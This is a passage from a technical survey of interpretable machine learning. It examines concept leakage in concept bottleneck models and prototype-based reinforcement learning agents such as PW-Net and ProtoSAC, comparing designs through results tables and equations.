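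Debole and colleagues concluded that foundation models were not yet an accurate substitute for expert labels. They tested fairly small models and expected larger ones to produce better labels at a higher cost. Better labels alone would probably not eliminate leakage, since the bottleneck trained on human labels still had a leakage score of 0.41 on faces.

### A low score without using the concepts

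*Measuring What Matters* compares leakage in four designs on its robot-classification task. The concept list covered only six of the ten kinds of feet, so 40% of the test robots had feet that no concept described. Besides the standard bottleneck, the comparison includes three designs that can pass more information to the label:

- CEM, a concept embedding model, represents each concept by a vector (a list of numbers) instead of a single value.
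- ProbCBM represents each concept by a probability distribution over vectors.
- ECBM trains concept detection and label prediction together, and predicts the label directly from the image unless someone corrects a concept.

The leakage scores in the table come from one training run and the accuracies are averages over ten. An ordinary black box reached 88%.

| Design | Concepts-task leakage | Interconcept leakage | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy after correcting all uncertain concepts (%) |
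|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0523 | 0.0124 | 77.6 | 85.7 |
| CEM | 0.0982 | 0.0240 | 85.8 | 87.6 |
| ProbCBM | 0.1084 | 0.0414 | 86.1 | 86.1 |
| ECBM | 0.0017 | 0.0000 | 74.0 | 84.3 |

CEM and ProbCBM leaked about twice as much as the standard bottleneck and were over eight points more accurate before any corrections. Someone who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the two models had nearly eliminated the accuracy lost by making a classifier interpretable.

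A low leakage score doesn't show that a model uses its concepts. ECBM has almost no measured leakage because its label prediction doesn't depend on its concepts. It can predict the label from the image alone, without encoding extra information in the concepts. Its concept readings may be free of extra information, but they don't explain the prediction, so ECBM fails the nativeness condition of Madsen and colleagues.

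Information hidden in a variable does not necessarily affect the answer. CEM's vectors contained the foot shape of robots with unfamiliar feet, and a probe trained on those robots recovered it with at least 99% accuracy in each of four runs. But CEM's label predictor, which had trained only on robots with familiar feet, made little use of it. The predictor's accuracy was about 90% on robots with familiar feet and 71% to 83% on the others.

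Leakage results also depend on which part of the model is measured. Parisini and colleagues found that stronger concept supervision reduced leakage in CEM's concept probabilities but increased the information its vectors carried about other concepts. The label predictor takes the vectors as input, so someone who measured only the probabilities would have seen an improvement and missed the increase.

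### What happens when someone corrects a concept

Leakage can make a model less accurate when an expert replaces its concept values with the true ones. In the four-species example, the model identifies species B by a "red beak" value of 0.55. If an expert sees the red beak and enters 1, the value is closer to 0.95, the usual value for species A, so the model wrongly answers A. Likewise, entering 0 for species C makes the model answer D. If the expert enters the true value for every photograph, accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, even though the model had every concept right to begin with.

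*Measuring What Matters* tested for this effect by "correcting" models with their own answers, rounded to yes or no. The rounding never changed whether a concept was marked present or absent, so a model that used only the yes or no should have been unaffected. A label-free bottleneck with concepts written by a language model lost 7.8 points of accuracy on the affected robots, both with these corrections and with the true values. When CLIP labeled concepts that people could have listed, the loss was 11.3 points with the rounded answers and 14.7 with the true values. The models had relied on the exact graded values, which any correction erases.

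When the standard bottleneck was trained on accurate concept labels, rounding its concept predictions did not lower its accuracy, and replacing them with the true values raised its accuracy on the affected robots by more than 25 points.

The same contrast appeared on real images. On skin photographs, correcting every uncertain concept raised the accuracy of a bottleneck with clinicians' labels from 69.0% to 83.8%, while a label-free one fell from 69.7% to 68.8%. On 25 of CUB's species, a bottleneck with human labels improved from 39.6% to 70.6%, while a label-free one fell from 84.8% to 44.5%. The bird result comes from a single run, and noisy human attribute labels limited the model that used them. Still, the label-free model led by 45 points before any corrections, and much of that advantage disappeared when it had to use the concepts as named.

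Such a loss could be dangerous in medicine. Parisini and colleagues imagine a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumor grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts describes. If training encodes information about spread in the value for tumor grade, a doctor who corrects the grade also unknowingly changes the model's estimate of spread.

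Improvement after a correction doesn't prove that leakage is absent. For each concept, CEM computes two vectors from the image $x$, $v^+(x)$ for "present" and $v^-(x)$ for "absent", and combines them using the concept's probability $p$:

$$v = p\,v^+(x) + (1-p)\,v^-(x).$$

A correction sets $p$ to 1 or 0, which selects one of the two vectors. CEM trains with random corrections, so it can learn to put more information about the label into the vector that a true correction will select. Parisini and colleagues call this alignment leakage. They found it in the bird data and in one artificial dataset, but not in three others. Where it occurs, a correction may raise accuracy partly by selecting the vector with more hidden information about the label.

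### When the images change

In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when new images differ from those used in training. Leakage helped on ordinary bird photographs. With only a quarter of the usual concepts, CEM reached 74.4% accuracy, compared with 56.5% for a standard bottleneck and 71.4% for a black box. CEM's accuracy dropped to 24.1% when random black and white specks covered 5% of the pixels.

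Human corrections should be especially useful when an image is damaged. A radiologist can often read a grainy X-ray that a network gets wrong, and could enter the right concepts by hand. In a standard bottleneck, each correction replaces a concept value with a fixed number. Once someone has corrected every concept, nothing from the damaged image reaches the label predictor, so accuracy is the same as on clean images.

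CEM does not recover in this way. Setting $p$ to 1 still leaves $v^+(x)$, which the network computed from the damaged image. Even after Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues corrected every concept, CEM was much less accurate on noisy images than on clean ones. They call this leakage poisoning, because the extra information that helped on familiar images now leads the label predictor to wrong answers. It also affected other designs that let information bypass the concepts.

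If the standard bottleneck's concept list is incomplete, corrections can raise its accuracy only as far as the listed concepts allow. On clean images, that limit was well below CEM's accuracy.

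## Can leakage be prevented, and should it be?

Leakage results partly from how designers train concept bottlenecks. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that ordinary training rewards a variable for containing its concept but never penalizes it for containing anything else. In the worst case, a variable named "red beak" could encode the whole photograph and still satisfy the concept loss.

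This is very nearly true when the label predictor receives unbounded scores, which the network converts into probabilities only for the concept loss. Suppose "red beak" has a score of 8 for species A and 5 for species B. The probabilities are 99.97% and 99.3%, so the concept loss is close to zero for both, but the label predictor can easily distinguish 8 from 5. It is less true when the label predictor receives probabilities. A value of 0.55 for a beak that really is red raises the concept loss, so joint training favors that value only if it makes the label easier to predict.

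### Penalizing the extra information

Almudévar and colleagues add a third term to the loss. If $z_j$ is the variable for a yes-or-no concept, training minimizes

$$L_Y + \beta\sum_j L_{C_j} + \gamma\sum_j (z_j - t_j)^2,$$

where the target $t_j$ is 3 when the concept is true and −3 when it is false. Training also adds random noise to every variable, which makes small departures from the target hard to use. The squared distance comes from an information penalty, $I(z_j; x \mid c_j)$, which is what the variable reveals about the image $x$ to someone who already knows the true concept.

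In the four-species example, a large $\gamma$ pulls the "red beak" values of A and B to the same number. This removes the leaked bit, so accuracy falls from 100% to the 50% that the concept allows. The penalty also gives "present" its own value, so an expert knows which number to enter as a correction.

To test the method, Almudévar and colleagues left some relevant properties off the concept list. They measured leakage as the share of the uncertainty about a missing property that the concept layer removes, beyond what the true concepts reveal. In one task, the model had to name the shape of an object in computer-generated pictures from the MPI3D dataset, and the concept list left out the object's horizontal position. The standard bottleneck had 28.1% leakage and named 99.9% of the shapes correctly. With the strongest penalty, leakage fell to zero and accuracy fell to 24.9%. About three-quarters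 of the standard model's answers had therefore depended on information that no concept described.

A weaker penalty can give a misleadingly good result. On Shapes3D, a similar dataset, it reduced leakage from 18.1% to 2.5% while accuracy stayed at 100%, but the strongest penalty reduced accuracy to 30.1%. The missing properties in Shapes3D were the colors of the floor and the wall. The variables probably still encoded the shape itself, which reveals little about either color separately, so a measure that checks one property at a time barely detected this leakage.

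The penalty reduced both leakage and accuracy less on photographs. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the strongest version lowered leakage only from 18.5% to 17.6% and accuracy from 73.8% to 70.5%. On CUB, with fewer than half of the attribute groups listed, leakage fell from 3.8% to 2.4% and accuracy from 77.6% to 73.5%. The variables remained good at detecting their own concepts, losing at most half a point.

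Corrections also became more reliable. On CIFAR-10 and CUB, correcting many concepts could increase the standard bottleneck's errors, while models with a weak or medium penalty responded best to corrections of all the designs. Almudévar and colleagues argue that the lower accuracy should not count against their method, because it shows that the answers rely less on unnamed information. This is a good defense of the explanation, but the model still gives the user more wrong answers.

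### Passing on only yes or no

A simpler remedy is to round each concept value before the label predictor receives it, so that the predictor cannot use the network's degree of confidence. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) notes that irrelevant concepts can still carry label information after rounding. Independent training similarly keeps the label predictor from learning to use degrees of confidence. But Makonnen and colleagues point out that combining rounding with independent training lowers performance, because the concept and label predictors cannot adapt to each other during training.

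Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, blame part of the loss on missing concepts and part on estimating each concept separately. Suppose a blurry photograph shows either a furry animal or a scaly one, with equal probability. A network that estimates "fur" and "scales" separately gives each a probability of 50%, which implies a 25% chance that the animal has both. Their autoregressive version estimates the concepts in order and uses the earlier answers for the later ones:

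$$p(c \mid x) = \prod_k p(c_k \mid x, c_1, \dots, c_{k-1}).$$

Once the model has predicted fur, it can rule out scales. It draws 200 complete sets of yes-or-no concepts in this way and averages the label predictions. When an expert corrects one concept, the model reweights the sets, which changes the other concepts too.

The table shows the results on CUB with all 112 attributes. Concept accuracy here counts a photograph as correct only if the model gets every attribute right.

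| Bottleneck | All concepts right (%) | Species right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Graded values, independent training | 48.1 | 72.8 |
| Graded values, sequential training | 46.1 | 73.9 |
| Graded values, joint training ($\lambda = 0.1$) | 47.9 | 82.7 |
| Yes-or-no values | 68.0 | 79.5 |
| Yes-or-no values, autoregressive | 81.4 | 81.7 |

The autoregressive model came within a point of the best leaky one. Corrections steadily improved it but quickly made the jointly trained models worse. Some of its success may be due to CUB's labels, which are the same for every bird of a species. A network that uses earlier attributes to estimate later ones can learn each species' whole list, and getting all 112 right is almost the same as recognizing the species. The yes-or-no models also used a two-layer label predictor, while the graded ones used a weighted sum that a person can read.

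The remaining drawback is longer training time. By Havasi and colleagues' figures, training took about 4.6 hours instead of 53 minutes on CUB, and 58 minutes instead of 8 on hospital records, where the task was to predict a patient's early-warning score.

### Refusing inputs and exposing leaks

In *GlanceNets*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2022) combine two safeguards. The model learns to compress each image into variables from which it could rebuild the image. Training aligns some of these variables with the concepts, and the model predicts the label from those alone. The other variables can hold the rest of the image's information, which makes the concept variables less likely to hold it. The model also checks whether an image resembles its training data and gives no prediction if it does not. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023), by the same three researchers, acknowledges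 that GlanceNets need a moderate number of concept labels. Refusing to answer is also a drawback, though an accuracy score that covers only the answered images would not show it.

Designers can also leave the leak in place and show where it is. In *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024) first train a decision tree on true yes-or-no concepts. At each leaf, they then check whether the graded values of the concepts on that path can split the examples there further. They attribute any further split to leakage, because the yes-or-no tree had already stopped there.

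In the four-species example, the tree splits on whether the beak is red and ends with species A and B in the same leaf, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. Splitting that leaf on whether the "red beak" value exceeds 0.75 separates them completely, so that branch leaks 1 bit. A person can see which predictions depend on the leak and can remove the extra split, but can't tell from the rule what a value above 0.75 means. The method works only with a decision tree as the label predictor.

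### Making room for unnamed information

Some designers instead give the label predictor more information than the concepts contain. CEM does this with a vector for each concept. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) reported in *Concept Embedding Models* that it equaled or beat black boxes of the same size. On a set of celebrity faces with only six concepts and 256 classes, it was five percentage points more accurate than the black box. It also responded well to simulated expert corrections, partly because its training included random corrections.

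Much of the evidence that CEM is readable could equally be evidence of leakage. When CEM was trained with only 28 of CUB's concepts, a simple classifier could recover the other 84 from CEM's vectors with an average accuracy of 94.3%. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues took this as a sign that the vectors were interpretable, but it also means that the vectors for 28 concepts contained a good deal of information about 84 others. CEM also tolerated a few wrong corrections better than bottlenecks that represent each concept with a single value. The researchers suggest that the wrong vector still carried information about the label. If so, the model was getting part of its answer from something other than the concept.

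Almudévar and colleagues' measurements support the less favorable interpretation. On MPI3D, CEM's leakage was 43.2%, higher than the 35.0% of a black-box model trained without concept labels.

A residual channel is more transparent because it keeps the unnamed variables separate from the concepts. But the label predictor may then ignore the concepts, a risk that both *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (2023) and *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describe. In the CEM experiments, correcting the concepts in a hybrid of this kind had little effect on its answers. Designers of language models face the same choice. Madsen and colleagues kept a residual in Steerling-8B because removing it sharply reduced capability.

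### Does the channel do work that the concepts could do?

If a residual channel supplied only what the concept list lacked, it would be a reasonable price for an incomplete list. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, tested whether that is all it does. They replace the channel's contents with something that does not depend on the image and count how often the answer stays the same. If $y_i$ is the model's normal answer for image $i$ and $\bar y_i$ its answer without the channel, the score is

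$$\text{SIS} = \frac{1}{n}\,\big|\{\, i : y_i = \bar y_i \,\}\big|.$$

Debot and Marra rounded the concepts to yes or no, so extra information could reach the label only through the channel. In one task, the model had to add two handwritten digits, and the concepts were the digits themselves, so they included everything needed to find the sum. Models trained only for accuracy still relied heavily on the channel, even CEM and others whose label predictors were flexible enough to do the addition from the concepts. When the researchers penalized differences between the answers with and without the channel, the models with flexible label predictors reached high accuracy without it.

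Like leaky concept values, the channel can make up for a label predictor that is too simple. A weighted sum of two concepts cannot express "exactly one of these two concepts is true". But if the channel carries one variable for "the first but not the second" and another for "the second but not the first", the weighted sum can express this by adding the two variables. On the addition task, models with a purely linear rule were accurate only when they depended on the channel.

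On celebrity faces, much of the dependence on unnamed variables seems to have been unnecessary. A model with a weighted sum scored 84.94% without the penalty and 84.75% with it. The penalty shifted many of its largest weights for predicting "young" from unnamed variables to concepts such as gray hair. So residual channels recover accuracy that an incomplete concept list would lose, but ordinary training also uses them for information that the concepts could have supplied with almost no loss of accuracy.

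### The case for leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. Complete concept lists are rare outside research datasets, because experts cannot foresee every property a task will need and labeling is expensive. When the concepts omit information the task needs, an accurate model has to get it from somewhere else. A leak-free model would be less accurate, so in practice nobody would use it.

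He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Each concept's representation must divide into a part $\bar c_i$ that a correction changes and a remainder $R_i$ that it leaves alone. Let $R$ be all the remainders together, and let $c_{-i}$ and $\hat c_{-i}$ be the true values and the representations of the other concepts. Then

$$I(y; R \mid c) \approx I(y; x \mid c), \qquad I(y; \bar c_i \mid R_i, \hat c_{-i}) \approx I(y; c_i \mid c_{-i}).$$

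Sufficiency, on the left, means that the remainders contain all the information about the label that is in the image but not in the concepts. Localization, on the right, means that the changeable part contains the information that the concept itself provides about the label.

The four-species example shows why this matters for corrections. Suppose "red beak" is represented by two variables, one for the beak and a remainder that separates A from B and C from D. The concept supplies 1 bit and the remainder supplies the other, so both conditions hold. When an expert confirms that species B has a red beak, the remainder is unchanged and the model still answers B. With a single graded value, the same correction changed the model's answer from B to A.

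To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss for the label predictions that the model makes after every concept has received its true value. The lowest value this loss can reach is

$$H(y \mid c, R) = H(y \mid c) - I(y; R \mid c).$$

The data determine $H(y \mid c)$, so minimizing the loss maximizes the information about $y$ that the remainder adds to $c$. The proof assumes localization and a label predictor that can express the right rule. He hypothesizes that localization occurs because networks prefer simple solutions and that keeping each concept in one place is simpler than encoding it twice.

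His main experiment used 22 of CUB's concepts. A hybrid with 500 unnamed variables and the added loss reached 73.31% accuracy, against 47.61% for an independently trained bottleneck. It detected the concepts about as well, with an average ranking score of 93.65 against 93.90, and gained more from corrections. The two models also appeared to use the concepts in similar ways. Of the five largest weights for each species, they shared 4.31 on average, nearly as many as two independent bottlenecks that differed only in their random starting point (4.45). Without the added loss, the hybrid shared only 2.01.

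Espinosa Zarlenga's defense of leakage holds only under certain conditions. Several leaky designs stopped responding to corrections on the incomplete list until he added the loss, and the loss works poorly if a correction overwrites the leaked information. On animal photographs with nine of 85 concepts, jointly trained bottlenecks that represent each concept with a single value started out more accurate than independently trained ones but got worse as corrections accumulated. He accepts that leakage can encourage shortcuts and that leaky models can fail on unfamiliar images, as his earlier work on leakage poisoning showed, but he sets shortcuts aside as a problem of neural networks in general.

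### What the defense leaves unexplained

A good response to corrections shows that the concepts affect the answer, but not how much other information does. Debot and Marra make the general point that a model can rely heavily on its concepts and still keep a great deal of label information in the channel. The hybrid leads the independent bottleneck by almost 26 points, so on at least a quarter of the photographs it was right and the bottleneck was wrong. The hybrid's 22 concepts are unlikely to explain most of those answers.

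Comparing weights does not show how much the predictions depend on the unnamed variables either. Five hundred small weights can have more combined effect than five large ones. The unnamed variables also have no fixed scale, so a network can multiply one by ten and divide its weight by ten, which lowers that weight's rank without changing any prediction. A direct test would fix all 500 variables at constant values and count the answers that change, as Debot and Marra do. Espinosa Zarlenga does not report such a test.

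His strongest rejoinder is that a leak-free model with an incomplete concept list cannot fully explain its answers either. Its concepts cannot fully explain why a bird belongs to a species, but they can fully explain why the model gave its answer. If an independent bottleneck with yes-or-no concepts calls a sparrow a finch, its concepts account for the whole mistake, whereas the hybrid's concepts account for only part of any answer it gives, right or wrong. Shortcuts are also hard to set aside as a general problem, because exposing them is one of the main reasons to build a readable model.

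The defense is persuasive where accuracy matters most and an expert will be correcting concepts. Even there, it supports using a separate channel rather than wider concepts, because designers can switch the channel off and measure how many answers depend on it. That measurement isn't enough for someone checking whether a model uses a forbidden property, because the property could be encoded in the unnamed part of the model.

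The table compares the main designs under the same conditions, using Almudévar and colleagues' results with incomplete concept lists. The stochastic bottleneck also passes on yes-or-no values, but it models the links between concepts all at once instead of in a slow autoregressive sequence. For these two designs, leakage is measured on the variables before rounding, so the figures overstate how much reaches the label. The differences in leakage on CUB are small compared with the variation between runs.

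| Design | MPI3D accuracy (%) | MPI3D leakage (%) | CUB accuracy (%) | CUB leakage (%) | Response to corrections (CIFAR-10 and CUB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | 100.0 | 35.0 | 77.4 | 3.8 | No concepts to correct |
| Standard bottleneck | 99.9 | 28.1 | 77.6 | 3.8 | Errors can rise after many corrections |
| CEM | 100.0 | 43.2 | 77.5 | 3.9 | No separate conclusion drawn |
| Autoregressive, yes-or-no | 24.2 | 28.2 | 75.5 | 3.9 | Better than standard |
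| Stochastic, yes-or-no | 24.2 | 24.3 | 73.5 | 3.6 | Better than standard |
| Information penalty, weak | 92.7 | 10.7 | 78.3 | 3.4 | Among the best |
| Information penalty, medium | 46.0 | 6.7 | 77.4 | 2.8 | Among the best |
| Information penalty, strong | 24.9 | 0.0 | 73.5 | 2.4 | Gains most when many concepts are corrected |

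## Can an agent act through prototypes without losing reward?

Unlike a classifier's mistakes, an agent's can compound, because each action affects the state in which it takes the next one. If a readable layer makes a simulated car steer slightly too little in every bend, the car may end up on the grass, in states that its training never covered. Researchers therefore judge a readable agent mainly by its total reward, and less by how often it picks the right action.

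Kenny, Tucker and Shah (2023) introduced the Prototype-Wrapper Network (PW-Net) in *Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-Friendly Prototypes*. It makes a trained agent choose its actions by comparing the current state with a few stored ones. They found that PW-Net agents performed no worse than black-box agents.

### A trained agent with a new last layer

PW-Net starts from an agent whose training is finished. The agent's encoder turns a state $s$, such as an image of the road, into a list of features $z = f_{\text{enc}}(s)$. Its last layer turns those features into actions with a weighted sum,

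$$\pi(s) = Wz + b.$$

PW-Net keeps the encoder unchanged and replaces only this last layer. Borzillo, Ragno and Capobianco (2023), in *Understanding Deep RL agent decisions*, describe how the replacement works. People choose the prototypes, which are states that typify each action. For prototype $j$ of action $i$, a small layer $h_{i,j}$, called a projection, converts the features into a form that the network can compare with the prototype $p_{i,j}$. ProtoPNet's similarity formula scores the comparison, and the strength of action $i$ is

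$$a'_i = \sum_j W'_{i,j}\,\text{sim}\big(h_{i,j}(z),\, p_{i,j}\big).$$

People also set the weights $W'$ by hand. Training adjusts only the projections so that the new layer's actions match those the original agent took in recorded runs.

*Prototype-Wrapper Network (PW-Net)*, Ecosyste.ms' copy of the notes that accompany the code, lists four prototypes for driving: a left turn, a right turn, accelerating and braking. Suppose the current state has a squared distance of 1 from the left turn, 9 from the right turn and 2 from accelerating. The similarities are then about 0.7, 0.1 and 0.4. If steering runs from −1 (full left) to 1 (full right), and the two turns have weights of −1 and 1, the car steers at −0.7 + 0.1 = −0.6. With a weight of 1 for accelerating, it also accelerates at 0.4. A person can see that the car turns left because the network scores its state as closer to the stored left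 turn than to the right one.

Each PW-Net prototype is a whole state, whereas ProtoPNet's prototypes are patches of an image. PW-Net's explanations therefore cannot put a box around the wrong region, but they also do not show which part of the state made it similar to the prototype.

### Rewards in six environments

*Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Vamshi and Yang, 2026) compares PW-Net with the original agents, the paper's own method of choosing prototypes automatically, and a version that learns its prototypes while it learns to act. The environments are a racing game, a two-legged walking robot, a simulated human body that has to stand up, Pong, a moon landing, and Acrobot, in which the agent swings up a two-part pendulum. The reward scales differ between environments, but higher is always better.

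| Environment | Black box | PW-Net | Automatic prototypes | Prototypes learned jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Racing | 219.56 | 220.72 | 220.91 | −10.23 |
| Bipedal Walker | 312.32 | 308.27 | 312.10 | 197.85 |
| Humanoid Standup | 74,930.50 | 74,980.37 | 75,112.60 | Not reported |
| Pong | 12.07 | 10.72 | 14.96 | 8.64 |
| Lunar Lander | 214.75 | 216.38 | 218.01 | 131.01 |
| Acrobot | −85.54 | −84.67 | −83.12 | Not reported |

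The PW-Net column combines results from 2023 and 2026. For Car Racing and Pong, Vamshi and Yang reran the black boxes but kept PW-Net's 2023 figures, because those depend on prototypes that people had selected in a survey. They ran PW-Net themselves in the other four environments, where nobody had picked prototypes by eye, and chose prototypes by simple rules, such as taking the recorded state closest to "full power to this motor and none to the others" or the average state for each action. The evidence that an agent loses little reward with human-chosen prototypes therefore comes from two games, and in both it compares a 2023 run of PW-Net with a 2026 run of the black box.

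PW-Net's lead of about one point in Car Racing is too small to be meaningful. Borzillo and colleagues measured the same black box at 218.41 and PW-Net at 218.57. In Bipedal Walker, PW-Net loses four points, or about 1.3%. In Pong, where the reward is the margin of victory in a game to 21, PW-Net's margin is 1.35 points smaller than the black box's. Borzillo and colleagues report the same PW-Net score and 11.94 for the black box, so the loss is probably real but small.

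The automatic version beats the black box in Pong by nearly three points, which is surprising because it learned by copying that black box. An imperfect copy makes some different moves, and these can turn out better. Vamshi and Yang suggest that comparing states with prototypes helps the copy generalize. They also found that changing several of their method's settings affected the reward in Pong, so favorable settings may explain part of the lead.

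An agent that learns its own prototypes seems to lose much of its reward in the last column, but the size of the loss depends on how researchers build and train the agent. With a score of −10.23, the car can barely drive. Vamshi and Yang blame learning prototypes and good actions at the same time, and they separate the two steps in their own method. Borzillo and colleagues built a similar version that scored 112.05 in Car Racing.

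Borzillo and colleagues also showed that the failure is avoidable. Their Shared-PW-Net learns its prototypes while it learns to copy the agent, and it reached 219.35 in Car Racing and 13.03 in Pong. It has a small pool of prototypes that several actions can share, an idea from the image classifier ProtoPool. They grouped the states in which the original agent took each action and started the prototypes at the centers of the groups. With only four prototypes, this scored 219.20 in Car Racing, compared with 211.48 for a random start. During training they also repeatedly replaced each prototype with the nearest recorded state.

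Sharing prototypes makes the explanation shorter but more ambiguous. In one Shared-PW-Net with six prototypes, the same stored state supports both steering left and accelerating. Borzillo and colleagues interpret the accelerating prototypes as roads without pronounced curves, so this state has to represent both a left bend and a fairly straight road. A reader who sees it in an explanation cannot tell which one the network responded to.

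### Letting a program pick the examples

Choosing prototypes by hand is practical when the states are pictures of a road. But in Humanoid Standup, the simulated body has 17 controls and its state is a long list of numbers that few people could interpret. Vamshi and Yang therefore select prototypes from the agent's runs.

They record the encoder's features and the agent's action at each step, and sort the states into classes by action. If an action consists of several continuous controls, the class is the control the agent uses most strongly. They then train a one-layer network $g$ that maps the features to 50 numbers. Each class has a movable reference point, called a proxy, in this new space. One part of the training loss pulls states toward the proxy of their class and pushes them away from the other proxies.

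A second part of the loss preserves the shape of the data. States from a run tend to lie on a curved surface within the space of features, and a small piece of such a surface is nearly flat. Vamshi and Yang build each flat piece by starting from one state and adding its neighbors one at a time, keeping a neighbor only if a three-dimensional flat surface still fits all the points well. From these pieces they calculate a similarity $s_{ij}$ between 0 and 1 for every pair of states, and training minimizes

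$$\sum_{i,j}\Big(2(1-s_{ij}) - \lVert g(z_i)-g(z_j)\rVert\Big)^2.$$

Two states on the same piece with a similarity of 1 should end up at the same point, and two unrelated states at a distance of 2. After training, the recorded state nearest to each proxy becomes the prototype for that proxy's class. The prototypes then stay fixed while PW-Net's projections learn to copy the agent as before.

This avoids a weakness of averages, which can fall between two groups of states and resemble neither. It takes about seven hours of computing, or two with parallel processing, and requires no human judgment. But sorting states by their strongest control ignores the direction of movement, except in Car Racing, where left and right are separate classes. A walking robot's hard forward and backward hip swings therefore belong to the same class, and a single stored state must represent both. The reward cannot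 be used to detect this problem because it measures only how well the robot walks.

In Bipedal Walker, adding prototypes raised the reward until it leveled off. In Pong, the reward rose at first and then fell, which Vamshi and Yang attribute to noise in the features that the encoder extracts from pixels. They leave open how to choose prototypes for a system with far more possible actions, such as a language model that selects each word from a large vocabulary.

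### Why copying an agent costs so little

The small loss of reward is less surprising given that PW-Net replaces only the agent's last layer. The encoder has already extracted what the agent needs to choose an action, such as where the road is and how it bends, since a single weighted sum of the features is enough to produce that action. A PW-Net explanation covers only this final step.

PW-Net also has a much easier training task than an agent that learns from reward, because it is given the black box's action for every recorded state and does not have to discover good actions by trial and error. It needs a fully trained black box to copy, so it cannot replace any of that training. Borzillo and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and propose training prototype agents directly as the next step.

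A more serious problem is that the projections could make the explanations circular. The original agent computes its steering as a weighted sum of the features, $a = w \cdot z + b$, and a projection can compute the same sum. If it keeps only this number for both the current state and the stored left turn, their similarity depends only on how close the two steering values are. "This state resembles the stored left turn" would then mean only that the encoder's features produce a left turn. Two states that look nothing alike could count as a perfect match.

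Training does not discourage this, because it rewards the projections only for reproducing the agent's actions. Neither Borzillo and colleagues nor Vamshi and Yang tested how much the similarity scores depend on visible resemblance and how much on the action alone. A simple test would be to predict each similarity score from the original agent's action. If the predictions were nearly perfect, the prototypes would work as labels for actions and explain very little about why the agent chose those actions.

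*ProtoX* (Ragodos, Lin and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes visual similarity from what it calls scenario similarity, meaning that the agent takes the same action for similar reasons. In Super Mario, a green pipe and a hole in the ground look different, but the player has to jump over both. Two nearly identical frames can also require different actions if one comes just before a jump and the other just after it.

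ProtoX is a separate network that imitates an agent from recordings, without access to the agent's encoder. Ragodos and colleagues first train an encoder to place two states close together if they occur at nearly the same time and receive the same action. They then freeze it and add a layer $A$ that can move other states together, so that the pipe ends up near the hole. To stop this layer from undoing the visual similarities, they penalize

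$$\lVert A^\top A - I\rVert^2,$$

which is zero when $A$ leaves all distances unchanged. PW-Net's projections have no comparable restraint.

The penalty limits how far a match can depart from what a person would recognize, but it does not show why the agent acted. Training uses only states and actions, so it cannot determine whether two jumps were made for the same reason. Mario also jumps to hit bricks, and a network could group those frames with the pipe frames because the button is the same. ProtoX imitates an agent but does not replace it, so Ragodos and colleagues are right to present it as a post-hoc explanation.

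Whether PW-Net's explanations are post-hoc depends on which network chooses the actions. If the wrapper controls the car, its similarities produce the actions, so the last step meets the nativeness condition of Madsen and colleagues. If the original agent keeps control and people use the wrapper to explain it, the explanation is post-hoc. In Pong, PW-Net chose the same action as the black box about 89% of the time, so Rudin's objection to explanations that match a black box 90% of the time applies almost exactly. Some disagreements are harmless, though, because several of Pong's six actions move the paddle in the same way.

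Two copies of an agent can earn similar rewards even if one matches the original's actions much less closely. In Car Racing, Shared-PW-Net's actions had a mean squared error of 0.44 relative to the black box, about seven times PW-Net's 0.06, yet their rewards were nearly equal. Two poorer versions both scored about 112, with errors of 343.80 and 2.88. Someone who wants to understand the original agent should therefore compare its actions with the copy's state by state.

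### Prototypes from the start of training

An agent that learns from reward through its prototypes can't rely on an already trained black box. Akrour, Tateo and Peters (2020) took an early step toward such an agent in *Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Interpretable Experts*. They restricted the policy to a short, readable hierarchy of simple rules, but used a complex network to estimate how much reward each choice would bring. A project report from the same group, published by HKHLR, a German network for high-performance computing, concluded that readable policies often require a more complicated algorithm and more computing resources, neither of which would show up in a comparison of final rewards.

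*This State Looks Like That* (2026) applies the same division of labor to prototypes. Its agent, ProtoSAC, builds on Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a standard method with two networks. The actor chooses actions, while the critic estimates their future reward and guides the actor's training. ProtoSAC gives the actor a set of prototypes, each of which represents a cluster of similar states and has its own range of suitable actions, described by a bell curve. If $w_k(s)$ is the share of the total similarity that belongs to prototype $k$, and that prototype's bell curve has mean $\mu_k$ and spread $\sigma_k$, such a mixture has the form

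$$\pi(a \mid s) = \sum_k w_k(s)\,\mathcal{N}(a;\,\mu_k,\sigma_k^2).$$

Suppose a lunar lander's state is 80% similar to the prototype "falling fast", which has an average thrust of 0.9, and 20% similar to the prototype "nearly landed", which has an average thrust of 0.1. The average thrust for this state is then $0.8(0.9) + 0.2(0.1) = 0.74$. A person could see how much each prototype contributed and what the agent would do if the state matched only one of them.

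ProtoSAC matched the reward of ordinary SAC on eight control tasks, from balancing a pendulum to landing a lunar module. Its agent had to learn its actions through prototypes, so this is stronger evidence that prototypes need not reduce reward than PW-Net's results are. ProtoSAC also handles continuous actions directly, without sorting them into classes first.

The result may not extend to harder tasks, where the small, readable policies of Kohler and colleagues performed worse than expert networks. Controlling a pendulum takes only a few kinds of response, which a handful of prototypes can cover. An agent that plays a complicated game from pixels might need far more prototypes, or an encoder that does most of the computation before the prototype comparison.

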